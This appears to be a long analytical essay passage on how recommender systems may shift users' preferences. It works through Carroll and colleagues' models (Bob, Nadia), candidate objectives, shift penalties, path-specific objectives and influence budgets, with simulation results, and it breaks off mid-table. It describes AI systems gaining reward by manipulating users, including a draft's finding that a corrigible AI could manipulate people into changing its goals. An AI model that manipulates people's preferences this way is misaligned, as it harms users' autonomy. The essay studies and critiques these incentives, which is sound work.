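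To find that agreement, a platform would have to compare people with different histories, not just watch one feed's score rise. The groups may also disagree. If each prefers what it was given, the objection that all curators shape taste does not help choose between the feeds. The objection also does not answer the premise that the score cannot distinguish welcome changes from unwelcome ones. A tutor who has changed what a pupil enjoys can still judge the teaching by checking the pupil's algebra, but a platform that relies on preferences alone can judge its feed only by preferences it helped to form.

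## Which preferences should count: before, during or after the change

If a platform knew which of a user's changing preferences should count, it could avoid judging its feed by preferences the feed had produced. It could rank videos by what the user wanted before joining, what they want at each moment, or what they will think when they look back. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this choice mathematically and compares eight ways of making it.

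### A model of a person who can change

Engineers usually describe a planning problem as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of situations, a set of actions, the probabilities of what follows each action, and one fixed reward function that scores every step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward. Carroll and colleagues replace the fixed reward function with a family of them and call the result a dynamic-reward Markov decision process:

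M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

S is the set of situations, and A is the set of actions. Θ is the set of states of mind the person could reach, and R_θ is the score the person would give a step while in state of mind θ. T gives the probabilities of what follows each action, including any change in the person's state of mind.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing them turns him into a believer, and leaving him alone turns him back. He scores the two actions like this:

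| | Left alone | Shown conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a believer | −100 | 100 |

Each version of Bob has preferences about every step, including steps when he would be the other version. Ordinary Bob doesn't want conspiracy theories even at steps when he would have come to enjoy them, and the believer wants them even at steps when he would have stopped believing.

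A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it maximizes

E[ R_θ(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + R_θ(s_H₋₁, a_H₋₁, s_H) ]

where H is the horizon, the number of steps that count. Over ten steps, ordinary Bob gives 100 points to a feed that always leaves him alone and −1,000 to one that always shows him conspiracy theories. The believer gives them −1,000 and 1,000. A case is *normatively ambiguous* when no single policy is optimal with respect to every θ in Θ. Bob's case is ambiguous because the best policy for either version of him is the worst for the other.

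An engineer can treat Bob's state of mind as part of the situation, so that a single function R(s, θ, a) covers both rows of the table, but someone still has to decide which row applies to each step. If the engineer judges each step by the preferences Bob has at that step, they have chosen to count preferences during the change.

The model's "state of mind" includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences, because current methods of learning what people want cannot reliably separate them. Bob is an easier case than Nadia because his scores may depend on false beliefs. If the conspiracy theories are false, that is a reason to discount the scores he gives while believing them, whenever that is. Carroll and colleagues mention that a designer could score each step as the person would if their beliefs were correct. Nadia came to like quarrel videos without being mistaken about anything, so a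 platform could not decide which of her ratings to use by correcting her beliefs.

### How the horizon changes the best policy

Real-time reward scores each step by the person's state of mind at that step. Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning come close to maximizing it, because each click reflects the user's state of mind at that moment. For Bob, the first conspiracy theory scores −100 and every later one scores +100.

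| Steps | Always left alone | Always shown conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Over H steps, showing Bob conspiracy theories earns 100H − 200 points and leaving him alone earns 10H, so converting him scores higher once the horizon is longer than two steps. If ordinary Bob gave 90 points for being left alone instead of 10, converting him would score higher only beyond 20 steps, and if he gave 100, it never would.

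Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a simple class of cases. There are finitely many situations and actions, nothing happens by chance, and the person has two possible states of mind. The person starts in the first and moves to the second only if the system takes a particular action, which must be reachable. The move is permanent. Suppose some policy earns more real-time reward per step after the change, averaged over the long run, than any policy that avoids the change. Then, if the horizon is long enough, every optimal policy changes the person, because any reward lost in making the change is eventually outweighed by the higher average afterward.

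The theorem does not quite cover Bob, because he recovers when the system leaves him alone, but the same arithmetic applies to him. The theorem does not show whether a change is good or how often real people give higher scores after a feed has changed them.

A short horizon leaves a system nothing to gain from slow influence, but it can also hide the harm influence does, as with clickbait. Suppose a trusting reader gives 5 points to an ordinary news story and 8 to clickbait, but loses trust after one piece of clickbait and then gives everything 1 point. A system that plans for only one slot picks clickbait because 8 is more than 5. Over ten slots it gets 17 points, while ordinary news would have got 50. A system that planned for two slots would have started with news. Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

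Lengthening the horizon to prevent clickbait may make it worthwhile for the system to influence users more slowly, such as by building a compulsive habit. In one of the paper's constructed cases, influence is optimal only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, so lengthening the horizon can first create an incentive to influence users and then remove it.

It can also be hard to tell how long a system's horizon is. In 2016 YouTube chose one video at a time, which looks myopic, but it based each choice on the watch time it predicted for the whole session, including later videos. Carroll and colleagues show that if a platform keeps deploying such a system and retraining it on the results, and its predictions are accurate enough, it ends up with the policy that reinforcement learning would have found. Real predictions are noisier and audiences change, so nobody knows how close actual platforms come to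 that policy.

### Eight objectives

The eight objectives differ mainly in which of a person's states of mind they use to score each step. In the table, Bob starts as his ordinary self unless otherwise noted.

| Objective | Whose scores count | What the feed does with Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob as he is at each step | Converts him if the horizon is at least three steps | Rewards turning people into higher scorers |
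| Final reward | Bob as he is at the end, for every step | Converts him even with a horizon of one step | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | Bob as he was at the start, for every step | Leaves him alone, but keeps him a believer if he starts as one | Holds people to views they have dropped |
| Natural-shift reward | Bob as he would have been at each step without the feed | Leaves him alone | Cannot aim to improve on how he would have developed, and can still cause harmful changes |
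| Constrained real-time reward | Bob as he is at each step, but the feed may not alter how his state of mind develops | Leaves him alone | Blocks welcome changes too |
| Myopic reward | Bob as he is now, for the next step only | Leaves him alone, but keeps him a believer if he starts as one | Allows clickbait and plans badly |
| Privileged reward | One state of mind that the designer selects | Depends on which Bob the designer selects | Somebody must know the right choice |
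| Unambiguous desirability | Every Bob he could become, each of whom must find the policy at least as good as inaction | Leaves him alone | Often allows nothing but inaction |

Real-time reward adds up scores from different states of mind, so it can favour a policy that the person opposes throughout. In another of the paper's examples, a person at first gives 5 points for being left alone and 0 for being influenced. Once influenced, they become easier to please, like the user whose ratings rose as her feed narrowed, and give 25 and 20 instead. They still prefer being left alone by five points. Yet over ten steps, leaving them alone earns 50 points, while influencing them nine times and then stopping earns 185.

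Real-time reward makes sense as an objective only if the two Bobs use the same scale, and their scores alone cannot establish that they do. A defender could reply that if ordinary Bob minded so much, he should have scored the first conspiracy theory lower than −100. Over 30 steps, he would have to score it below −2,600 to make leaving him alone the better policy. But the believer could then raise his own scores, and each could keep changing his scores to outweigh the other's.

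Initial reward seems to prevent this problem, since a feed gains nothing by changing scores it will never use. But suppose Bob was already a believer when the platform first learned his preferences. The feed would then keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he lost his belief, it would convert him again, whatever he now said he wanted. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking him about his preferences again every year might not help, because a feed that had kept him a believer all year would get the same answer.

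Lock-in can also hold people to an aim they no longer share. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He is doing nothing about it, and an AI assistant could motivate him, but he will hate being a poet if he becomes one. An assistant that maximizes initial reward gets him writing and then encourages him forever, because he would originally have approved of every step, even though he now scores each one at −10.

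The poet example also shows that a system can change people even if it ignores changes in their preferences, because Derek's original ambition can be fulfilled only by a life that changes him. Natural-shift reward fails here too. Without the assistant, Derek would have kept dreaming of poetry, so the reward is still based on his old ambition. A feed could make the same mistake with someone who joins in January determined to follow every turn in politics but finds it unbearable by March.

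The last objective in the table, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, allows some influence. Suppose Taylor cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor will come to prefer whichever career they take up, but the undecided Taylor and both possible future Taylors agree that staying undecided is worst. An assistant may therefore persuade Taylor to take up either career. The objective also rules out doing nothing, because it rejects any policy if another acceptable one is better for at least one possible Taylor and worse for none. It provides no way to choose between the two careers.

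The test is stricter in Nadia's case. She originally rated documentaries 6 and quarrel videos 4, so if keeping her documentary feed counts as inaction, a switch to quarrel videos fails the test whatever she thinks later. A switch to string quartets would also fail if the ratings were the same.

### Choosing on behalf of a changing self

Philosophers have mostly discussed this as a problem people face in planning their own lives. Parfit distinguished the present-aim theory, on which it is rational to act on one's current aims, from the self-interest theory, on which one should do what will be best for oneself in the long run. Carroll and colleagues compare the present-aim theory to optimizing initial reward, perhaps with a new plan whenever the person's aims change. They find the self-interest theory harder to translate into an objective, because "best in the long run" does not specify who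 judges what is best.

Parfit also considered judging one's life timelessly, without giving any moment a special position, but rejected this as a practical possibility because people always evaluate at some particular time. A recommender that can plan for a whole year of Nadia's life at once has a similar limitation, because all its evidence of what she values comes from particular dates, most of them after it began to influence her.

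L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people have no ordinary rational basis for decisions that will change who they are. Someone deciding whether to make such a change can consult their current values or the values they would acquire, and the decision determines which they will live with. Edna Ullmann-Margalit had earlier raised a similar doubt about "big decisions".

Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) tries to restore a rational basis by giving each self a weight. The value of a plan is then a weighted average of its value to past, present and future selves:

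V(plan) = w₁U₁(plan) + w₂U₂(plan) + … + wₙUₙ(plan)

Each U is the value that one self places on the plan, each w is the weight given to that self, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose a feed used this formula for Bob, with fixed weights for his two states of mind. With equal weights, showing him a conspiracy theory is worth 0 on average per step and leaving him alone is worth −45, so the feed converts him. If ordinary Bob has a weight of 0.7, showing him a conspiracy theory is worth −40 and leaving him alone is worth −23, so the feed leaves him alone. The feed's choice changes when ordinary Bob's weight is about 0.65, whatever the horizon.

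Weighting lets a platform compromise between a user's earlier and later selves, whereas the eight objectives mostly pick one self or give every self a veto. A platform could, for example, give some weight to Nadia's new taste for quarrels while still counting her earlier preference for documentaries. It would also have to publish, or at least write down, the weights that its current methods leave implicit. But the outcome in Bob's case depends on those weights, and the formula does not supply them. A platform might reasonably give less weight to a self that its own feed created, but it would first need a way to judge influences.

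Carroll and colleagues consider Pettigrew's framework a significant step forward but raise two difficulties. If a person reassesses the weights at every decision, even reasonable weights can produce inconsistent plans. It is also unclear whether weights and values are separate, since ordinary Bob's score of −100 may already reflect how little he cares about his future happiness as a believer.

If a plan affects which selves will exist, the weights given to those selves can create an incentive to produce some rather than others. *Aggregating Utilities for Corrigible AI [Feedback Draft]* applies Pettigrew's approach to an AI that should allow people to change its goals. The AI maximizes expected value across all the goals it might end up with, and the draft concludes that it would have an incentive to manipulate people into changing them. It proposes penalties for goals that are valued more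 highly and for actions that take more effort. A feed that counted only the selves its users became would have a similar incentive to produce selves that give high ratings. Fixed weights for every self a user could become, as in Bob's calculation, remove that incentive.

### Ranking by what people endorse later

Several recent proposals would give more weight to later judgments. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026) describes a hypothetical feed that people would still be happy to have viewed weeks later. A few days after users saw an item, the system would ask them whether it was worthwhile. It would combine these ratings with occasional longer interviews and with information about what users are naturally drawn to, which items led them to other worthwhile ones, and when they would rather have done something else. Users could also request, for example, something "light but not mindless".

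A delay of a few days should help with clickbait, because disappointment has time to set in, and with videos that people watch on impulse and later regret. In both cases the user's standards stay the same and only the first reaction is misleading.

If the video changes those standards, the delay can make matters worse. Under real-time reward, the feed loses 100 points for the first conspiracy theory because Bob scores it before he becomes a believer. If he scores it one step later, he is already a believer and gives it 100, while leaving him alone would have earned 10. The delay removes the only penalty for converting him, so conversion earns more than leaving him alone from the first video on, as it does under final reward.

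A single video is unlikely to do this to a real person in three days. But if a taste takes six months to form, ratings collected three days after each video lag only three days behind the change. Forethought wants to combine several kinds of evidence so that the system does not optimize naively for any one of them. That would detect a video that people click on and later call a waste of time, but not a change in taste that raised every measure together.

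Forethought itself worries that people may not be able to judge afterwards which content was useful to them, and that a platform may need a good system before it can collect the data to build one. In *The Surprising Power and Complexity of Aligned Recommendations*, Griffith thinks the main obstacle is who pays. Griffith once built recommendations for a job site, where employers and applicants both wanted good matches and a simple algorithm worked well. Platforms funded by advertising lose money if satisfied users spend less time on them. This may explain why few companies will build such a feed, but a charity with no advertisers would still have to decide whether to use Nadia's preferences from before, during or after the change.

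Regret is more informative than satisfaction in one respect, because people who regret a change are judging it by standards that survived the change. The believer's lack of regret is much weaker evidence, because the feed may have caused it. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long Term User Value* (2025) treats widespread regret among users as a sign that a platform's design is failing them. The institute also suggests that small groups of users could deliberate about what a recommender should optimize, with the platform applying the results to everyone. A platform could include people who have barely used its feed, since the feed has had little chance to shape their views.

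A stricter test comes from the debate about nudges. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein proposed in 2019 that a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterwards that it left them better off. Pettigrew objected in 2022 that a nudge that manipulated people's preferences could pass this test, and suggested that people should judge the nudge beneficial both before and after. Carroll and colleagues say that unambiguous desirability generalizes Pettigrew's test to long sequences of actions.

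A platform could apply a rough version of this test to a sample of users by having them rate a fixed set of videos in January and again in June. It would count a new feed as an improvement only if both sets of ratings favoured it. The test would reject a feed of quarrels for Nadia, who rated them below documentaries in January. It might also reject string quartets that she had never properly heard, so the platform should let people sample both kinds of content before the first rating. Sampling would help with such discoveries, but the test would still reject every taste that she could acquire only slowly, including those she would be glad to have.

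### Whether a ninth objective could succeed

Carroll and colleagues' examples show that each of the eight objectives either permits some influence that seems wrong or forbids much influence that seems right. These failures alone are weak evidence that a ninth objective would also fail, but the paper also contains a broader argument, based on a second example with the same numbers as Bob's.

Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch. An AI trainer can leave her alone or nudge her to exercise, which makes her energetic. While tired, she scores being left alone at 10 and being nudged at −100. Once energetic, she scores being left alone at −100 and being nudged at 100, and she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Many people would say the trainer should nudge Diana and the feed should leave Bob alone. If they are right, any general rule based only on the scores and how actions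 change them gets one of the two cases wrong. The same is true of Pettigrew's weights, unless something other than the numbers sets them differently for Bob and Diana.

The argument depends on the verdict about Diana, which is open to doubt. Carroll and colleagues note that nudging her may be paternalistic, and they mark the outcome as hard to assess. Someone who would leave both people alone can accept constrained real-time reward. Carroll and colleagues assess five examples, and in none of them does that objective lead to undesirable behavior. The system leaves people alone in four and shows ordinary news in the clickbait case, so the only complaint is that it is too cautious. However, a feed has to rank something first, so it cannot do nothing, and they acknowledge that treating ordinary news as the default was somewhat arbitrary.

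The argument also depends on leaving out what makes the two cases different. Bob's new enthusiasm rests on false claims, while Diana's comes from having exercised. An objective could account for this difference if the system recorded it. Carroll and colleagues prove that any standard for scoring a whole history can be rewritten as an ordinary fixed reward function, provided the system keeps the full history. So if there is a right way to treat Bob and Diana, and the history contains the facts that make it right, some objective expresses it.

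The examples therefore don't show that no objective works. The argument from Diana does support a broader claim than that these eight fail, which is that no formula can settle the matter from people's scores and their timing alone. Carroll and colleagues conclude only that a straightforward solution may not exist. They doubt that designers could record everything relevant in practice, but they point out that people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of changing selves, and they hope that AI systems can too.

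They also acknowledge that their model cannot directly score a change of mind itself. Ordinary Bob can give −100 to each conspiracy theory he sees, but cannot separately object to becoming someone who would enjoy them.

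## Limits on how far a recommender may shift preferences

A platform could keep users' preferences as the target but penalize the feed for changing them, a penalty that Bob's own scores cannot supply. Carroll and colleagues proposed this in their 2022 paper on preference shifts, two years before the paper that introduced Bob. They choose a few ways a user's preferences could develop without much cause for worry, call these "safe shifts", and treat any large departure from them as suspect. They do not try to define which changes are good.

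### Forecasting a shift before launch

Before a new recommender reaches users, the platform trains a neural network to estimate each user's preferences at the next step. The training data are records of what earlier recommenders offered each user and what the user picked. Nobody can observe the preferences themselves, so a formula called a choice model converts the estimated preferences into a probability for each item on offer. Training then adjusts the network to give high probabilities to the items that users actually picked.

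To test a new recommender, the platform takes a user's record and generates the items the new system would offer next. It draws a simulated choice from the network's probabilities, adds the items and the choice to the record, and repeats. After many runs, it has a range of ways the user's preferences might develop.

The old feed may already have changed existing users' preferences. Carroll and colleagues therefore train another network to infer a user's initial preferences from later behaviour. The platform can then estimate how those preferences would have developed if a different recommender had served the user from the start. These estimates were somewhat less accurate than forecasts of future preferences.

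The platform must supply the choice model itself. Without one, it cannot tell from its records whether people's preferences changed or only the way they choose. Armstrong and Mindermann proved a similar difficulty for behaviour in general. When the researchers used a moderately wrong choice model, the network still estimated preferences fairly well but predicted choices less accurately. A real platform could notice those errors and use them to improve the choice model. But different preferences can lead to the same choices, so accurate predictions of clicks do not guarantee accurate estimates of preferences.

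### Putting a number on the shift

Let xₜ be the item a user picks at step t, uₜ the user's preferences under the new feed, and vₜ the preferences the user would have had on a safe course. As in Dean and Morgenstern's model, the product of an item and a set of preferences is how much the user likes it. The distance between the two courses is

D = E[ (x₀·u₀ − x₀·v₀) + (x₁·u₁ − x₁·v₁) + … + (x_T·u_T − x_T·v_T) ]

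where E stands for the expected value. D is large when people like what they pick only because the feed changed them. If Nadia comes to rate quarrel videos 8 and would have rated them 4 on the safe course, each one she picks adds 4.

The sum includes only the items a user picks. Suppose Marta's feed drops long articles and she stops wanting them, while her liking for everything else stays the same. D is then zero, because she no longer picks any long articles to compare. Carroll and colleagues note that other measures could replace theirs. To detect this change, a platform would have to compare Marta's ratings over time for a fixed set of items that includes long articles.

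They use two baselines for the safe course. The first is the user's initial preferences, held constant. They call this baseline "very crude" because people change their minds for many reasons besides a feed. The second is how the user's preferences would change under a feed of random items, which they call "natural preference shifts".

The penalized objective subtracts both distances from engagement. Let E₁ be the user's total liking for the chosen items under the preferences the feed produces, E₂ the total for the same items under the initial preferences, and E₃ the total under the random-feed preferences. With penalty weights a and b, the objective is

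E₁ − a(E₁ − E₂) − b(E₁ − E₃) = (1 − a − b)E₁ + aE₂ + bE₃

The penalty therefore amounts to judging one feed by three sets of preferences. If a and b are both one third, the three sets count equally. This resembles Pettigrew's weighted average of selves, except that one of the selves here may never exist.

It also means that the penalty discourages preference shifts but sets no limit on them. Suppose a random feed would have left Nadia's ratings at 6 for documentaries and 4 for quarrels. Once her tastes have changed, a quarrel video earns 8 + 4 + 4 = 16, while a documentary in her old feed earned 6 + 6 + 6 = 18, so the penalized feed keeps showing documentaries. But it would show quarrels to a user who started out rating them 5 and could come to rate them 9, because a quarrel video would then earn 9 + 5 + 5 = 19.

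### A test on simulated users

Carroll and colleagues tested the scheme on simulated users, because users' true preferences are known only in a simulation. Preferences and items are directions on a circle, and users like an item more the closer its direction is to their preference. Their preferences start near 130°. Users drift towards preferences they expect future items to satisfy, and they expect those items to resemble whatever is most common in the feed now. This drift is much like the adaptation Elster described.

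The researchers designed the environment so that manipulating users would increase engagement. Users choose more predictably near two points on the circle, 80° and 270°. If a feed offers equal amounts of a perfect match and of something that leaves the user indifferent, a user at 80° is about 2.7 times as likely to pick the match as the alternative, and a user at 270° is about 55 times as likely. A recommender can therefore get more engagement by moving users to 270°, far from where they began.

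The networks learned from 10,000 recorded sequences of ten steps each, with a quarter set aside for checking. The researchers then trained recommenders with and without the penalty, giving the three sets of preferences equal weight. The results below are averages over 1,000 runs, and the researchers had full access to the rules by which the simulated users change.

| Recommender | Liking under the preferences it produced | Under initial preferences | Under random-feed preferences | Combined |
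|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Unpenalized reinforcement learning got the most engagement and made users' preferences converge on one region of the circle. Its recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by the preferences those users started with. The myopic system pushed users the same way, but less strongly. With the penalty, reinforcement learning kept users' preferences much closer to the safe courses of change.

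The combined score of 16.05 is the sum that the penalized system was trained to maximize, so it shows that the training worked but not whether the resulting preferences were better for anyone. The researchers describe the loss of engagement as slight, but 5.28 is almost 30% below 7.49 and also below what the unpenalized myopic system achieved. A loss of that size would matter to a platform that depends on advertising.

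In the last row, the penalized system's recommendations suited users' initial preferences (6.21) better than the ones they had at the time (5.28), which makes the "distance" from the initial preferences negative. As a side effect, the formula can reward a feed for serving a user's initial preferences at the expense of their current ones.

A real platform would not know the rules that govern how its users change, so the researchers also trained recommenders entirely on the learned model of users. When tested on the true simulated users, the penalized system scored 15.52 on the combined measure and the unpenalized one scored 3.36. The learned model had predicted 15.15 and 7.17, which ranked the two correctly but gave the unpenalized, manipulative system more than twice its actual score. Such errors are to be expected when a new recommender leads people to preferences that few earlier users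 had, and those are the recommenders a platform most needs to detect.

The learned model also had an advantage that most platforms could not give it, because few have years of records from users on a nearly random feed. In half of the recorded sequences it learned from, the feed offered an even spread of all available items about four times out of five, as the random baseline always does.

### Why a random feed should count as natural

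Carroll and colleagues write in their 2024 paper that anyone who says a system influenced a person must answer "relative to what?" The 2022 paper's ideal comparison is with an "omniscient" user, who has access to all content, can take it in and fully controls how their preferences develop. No such users exist, so a random feed stands in for them because it at least removes the recommender's choices.

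A random feed is a poor substitute for omniscience in some ways. An omniscient Nadia could go straight to string quartets, but if one video in 10,000 is a string quartet and she watches 100 random videos a day, she would see only about two in six months. If creators post quarrels because earlier recommenders rewarded them, even a random feed reflects those recommenders' influence. Hardly anyone would stay on such a feed for six months, so the real alternative to a recommender might be television, a magazine or a sister's opinions.

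Even in the simulation, the random feed shifted preferences, drawing many users towards 80°, while the unpenalized recommenders drew them towards 270°. Using the random feed as the baseline therefore favours shifts towards 80° over shifts towards 270°, though nothing in the simulation makes preferences near 80° better for users.

The natural course can also be worse than the one a feed produces. Suppose a man rates betting videos 5, but his friends bet, so without any feed he would rate them 9 in a year. A feed that kept his rating at 5 by interesting him in other things would count as influencing him, because he would end up four points from his natural course. A feed that let him reach 9 would count as having no influence. Kanwal and Tran concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where people's existing course contains harm, such as addiction or discrimination.

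Using initial preferences as the baseline would work for the bettor, but it can lock other users into the preferences they started with. In the 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues describe a hypothetical user, Charlie, whose therapy chatbot encourages unhealthy patterns of thought because he approved of them at the start. Using both baselines, as the 2022 paper does, makes each one's failures less severe, but when the two conflict, the outcome depends on how the designer weighted them.

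Researchers trying to stop robots and other artificial agents from causing accidental damage have long faced the same choice of baseline. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) describes how a badly chosen baseline can give an agent new incentives to misbehave. Two of these incentives also apply to feeds.

An agent penalized for differences between the world and its initial state has a reason to reverse changes that other people made, which *Low impact agency* (2023) calls the interference problem. If Nadia's sister gets her interested in chess, a feed could reduce its penalty by steering Nadia back to her earlier preferences. Carroll and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that blindly minimizing the distance from initial preferences would produce a system that tries to keep people from changing.

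The other is the offsetting problem, which arises when the baseline is a world where the agent never acted. Suppose a feed helps Nadia learn Portuguese for a holiday. Once she is home, the feed can reduce its penalty by pushing her interest back down to where it would have been without the feed. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) notes that undoing one's effects is sometimes desirable. Many people would want a feed to reverse a taste for quarrels it had caused.

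That paper also describes a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing from that moment on. This removes the reason to undo past effects, because every new state becomes the starting point. For a feed, it would also allow slow influence. A shift of 0.1 points a week would never count as more than 0.1, although it adds up to more than five points in a year.

### Taking away the reward for influence

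A platform can also remove the recommender's gain from changing people, rather than weigh a penalty against it. As *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) explains, the incentive to change a user's opinions depends on two links: the content affects those opinions, and the changed opinions affect the system's score. A platform can break the second link, but it could break the first only by showing people nothing.

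*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) proposes removing the incentive to change users' preferences by rewarding the system for predicted clicks instead of real ones. A separately trained model of the user's original preferences predicts whether they would click on each post. The system is still rewarded for finding posts the user likes, but changing the user's preferences does not increase its reward because the model stays fixed.

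The proposal works only if the model describes the original user. A model trained on logs of whole viewing sessions would learn that the viewer in the prank example becomes more likely to click on pranks with each one shown. The system would then choose a long run of pranks, just as it would if it were rewarded for real clicks. To prevent this, Everitt and colleagues suggested training the model on posts offered individually. That model would give every prank the viewer's initial click probability of 0.3, below the 0.4 for documentaries, so the system would choose documentaries.

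*Discovering Agents* (2022) argues that Everitt and colleagues' diagram does not show which of these two models it describes. The paper's test is whether the trained system would recommend something different if people reacted differently to recommended content. With a model trained on ordinary click data, it would, so the system has adapted to its influence on people even though no arrow in the diagram shows this. The safety of the design therefore depends on where the training data came from.

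Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turn the idea into a general method. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what we want for it and easy for deliberate action to harm it, and they give a person's political beliefs as an example. A system should not use a delicate thing as a means to its goal. For each possible recommendation, the method asks what reward would follow if the user's tastes had developed as they would have after some default recommendation:

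- ordinary score = expected clicks after this recommendation, with the tastes it leads to
- path-specific score = expected clicks after this recommendation, with the tastes the default would have led to

A designer can set the default course of a user's tastes by simulating a trusted recommender, writing a rule for how tastes usually drift, or freezing tastes as they are now. If tastes are frozen, each of the next 30 pranks is worth 0.3, which removes the reason to start the series.

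Suppose an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts, and a person is standing on the short path beside a river. The long path earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but the agent can take it only if the person is out of the way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river, while an agent with a path-specific objective takes the long path. The second agent will take the short path, however, if the person falls in for some other reason or if it knocks them in by accident.

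A feed trained this way would serve Nadia's new interest in chess instead of resisting it, which avoids the interference problem. It would also serve a taste for quarrels that it had unintentionally given her. Farquhar and colleagues stress that removing the incentive to influence something delicate is enough only if that thing is stable, meaning that it is rarely harmed unless deliberately targeted. The evidence on drift suggests that tastes in videos may not be stable in this sense.

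Their simulation uses Krueger and colleagues' simulated news feed, in which interests shift under every recommender, even one that makes completely random recommendations. All three ways of setting the default slowed this drift but did not stop it. They caused no meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to training time. Context swapping, Krueger's own remedy, produced less drift at first but more in the end.

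Someone also has to decide what counts as delicate. In this simulation, the researchers protected users' interests but not their loyalty (how often they return), because they saw nothing wrong with earning loyalty through good service. As intended, loyalty changed about as fast as before. A platform that made the same choice would still have an incentive to build the kind of habits Pinterest's designers looked for.

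### An influence budget

Kanwal and Tran propose a fixed limit in place of a price. Their 2026 paper compares a user's expected preferences under a feed with those under a baseline feed, and calls the gap at each step Δₜ. A feed is acceptable only if

Δ₀ + Δ₁ + … + Δ_T ≤ B and Δₜ ≤ δ at every step

B is the budget for influence over the whole period, and δ is the most influence allowed in any single step. Neither limit may be exceeded, however much engagement would increase. The baseline might be minimal intervention for most systems and, for teaching software, a human tutor, who also changes what pupils like. The constrained objective among the eight in the 2024 paper amounts to a budget of zero.

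Kanwal and Tran intend δ to limit the speed of change, but it limits Δₜ, which is the whole gap between the two courses at step t rather than the gap's growth since the previous step. With weekly steps, B = 20 and δ = 2, a feed that moves Nadia two points in a single week stays within δ. If she then keeps her new taste, each further week adds another 2 to the total, and the budget runs out after ten weeks. A feed that moves her 0.1 points a week reaches a total of 19 after 19 weeks and exceeds the budget in the twentieth. A lasting change therefore keeps using up the budget, however slowly it began. To limit speed, the rule would have to cap how much Δ grows from one step to the next.

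The formula also compares averages. If a feed is equally likely to move a user two points left or right, the expected change is zero, and the feed uses none of its allowed shift. The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues avoids this by comparing the probabilities of every course a person's preferences might take. By that standard, any difference counts as influence, so the polarizing feed would count, but so would nearly every other feed.

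Kanwal and Tran leave open the size of the budget, the measure of distance and the baseline, which they describe as choices that depend partly on evidence and partly on values. More data about a person would not reveal how much a feed should be allowed to change them. A limit that ignores the direction of change also restricts changes the user would welcome.

### What a platform would have to find out

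None of these proposals has been through a test on real users, and each demands knowledge that platforms mostly lack.

| Proposal | What the platform must know about users | Tests in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for leaving safe shifts, by Carroll and colleagues | How their choices reflect their preferences, and how those preferences develop under varied feeds | Simulated users |
| Reward for the original user's predicted clicks, by Everitt and colleagues | What they would have clicked on before the feed changed them | None |
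| Path-specific score, by Farquhar and colleagues | Their present state of mind, and how it would develop by default | Simulated users |
| Influence budget, by Kanwal and Tran | Their expected preferences under both the feed and the baseline | None |

Even a perfect experiment would not be enough to calculate the path-specific score. A good recommendation may make a user more loyal, which affects later clicks both directly and by changing the user's tastes, because a loyal user sees more of the feed. The score should include only the direct effect, but no experiment on people can separate the two. Farquhar and colleagues show that, beyond a single step, researchers can calculate the score only in a simulation or by making further assumptions.

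The budget would be easier to try, at least for groups. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing what people choose in one fixed situation when their preferences can't be observed. A platform could randomly assign some users to its usual feed and others to a baseline feed, then offer both groups the same menu of videos after six months. If 60% of the first group and 35% of the second chose a video of a quarrel, the gap would be 25 percentage points. Researchers assigned feeds in this way for weeks or months in the field experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X.

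Such a trial would not need a model of anyone's mind. The platform should let everyone sample the available content first, to rule out the possibility that people only discovered what they already liked. It would also have to follow up those who left, since people who put up with a dull baseline feed for six months may be unusual. The platform could not tell from a difference between groups how far the feed had changed Nadia's preferences, which it would need to know to set a penalty or a budget for her feed.

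## Preferences about how one's own preferences change

An influence budget treats a new love of chess the same as a new taste for quarrels, even though the user may welcome the first and regret the second. A platform that knew this could encourage the interest in chess and stop reinforcing the taste for quarrels.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) that such wishes are central to being a person. A first-order desire is a desire to do or have something. A second-order desire is a desire to have or not have a particular first-order desire. Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants a drug but also wants not to want it. When he takes it, he acts on his strongest craving, but against the desire he identifies with.

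Wanting to have a desire does not always mean wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and would like to feel their craving to understand them, but does not want to take the drug. Similarly, a father may wish he could see why his son loves gaming streams without wanting to spend his evenings watching them.

### Liking or disliking one's own tastes

Ashton and Franklin (2022) apply this idea to feeds in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*. They sort preferences by whether a person likes something and whether the person likes that about themselves.

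| | Likes the content | Dislikes the content |
|---|---|---|
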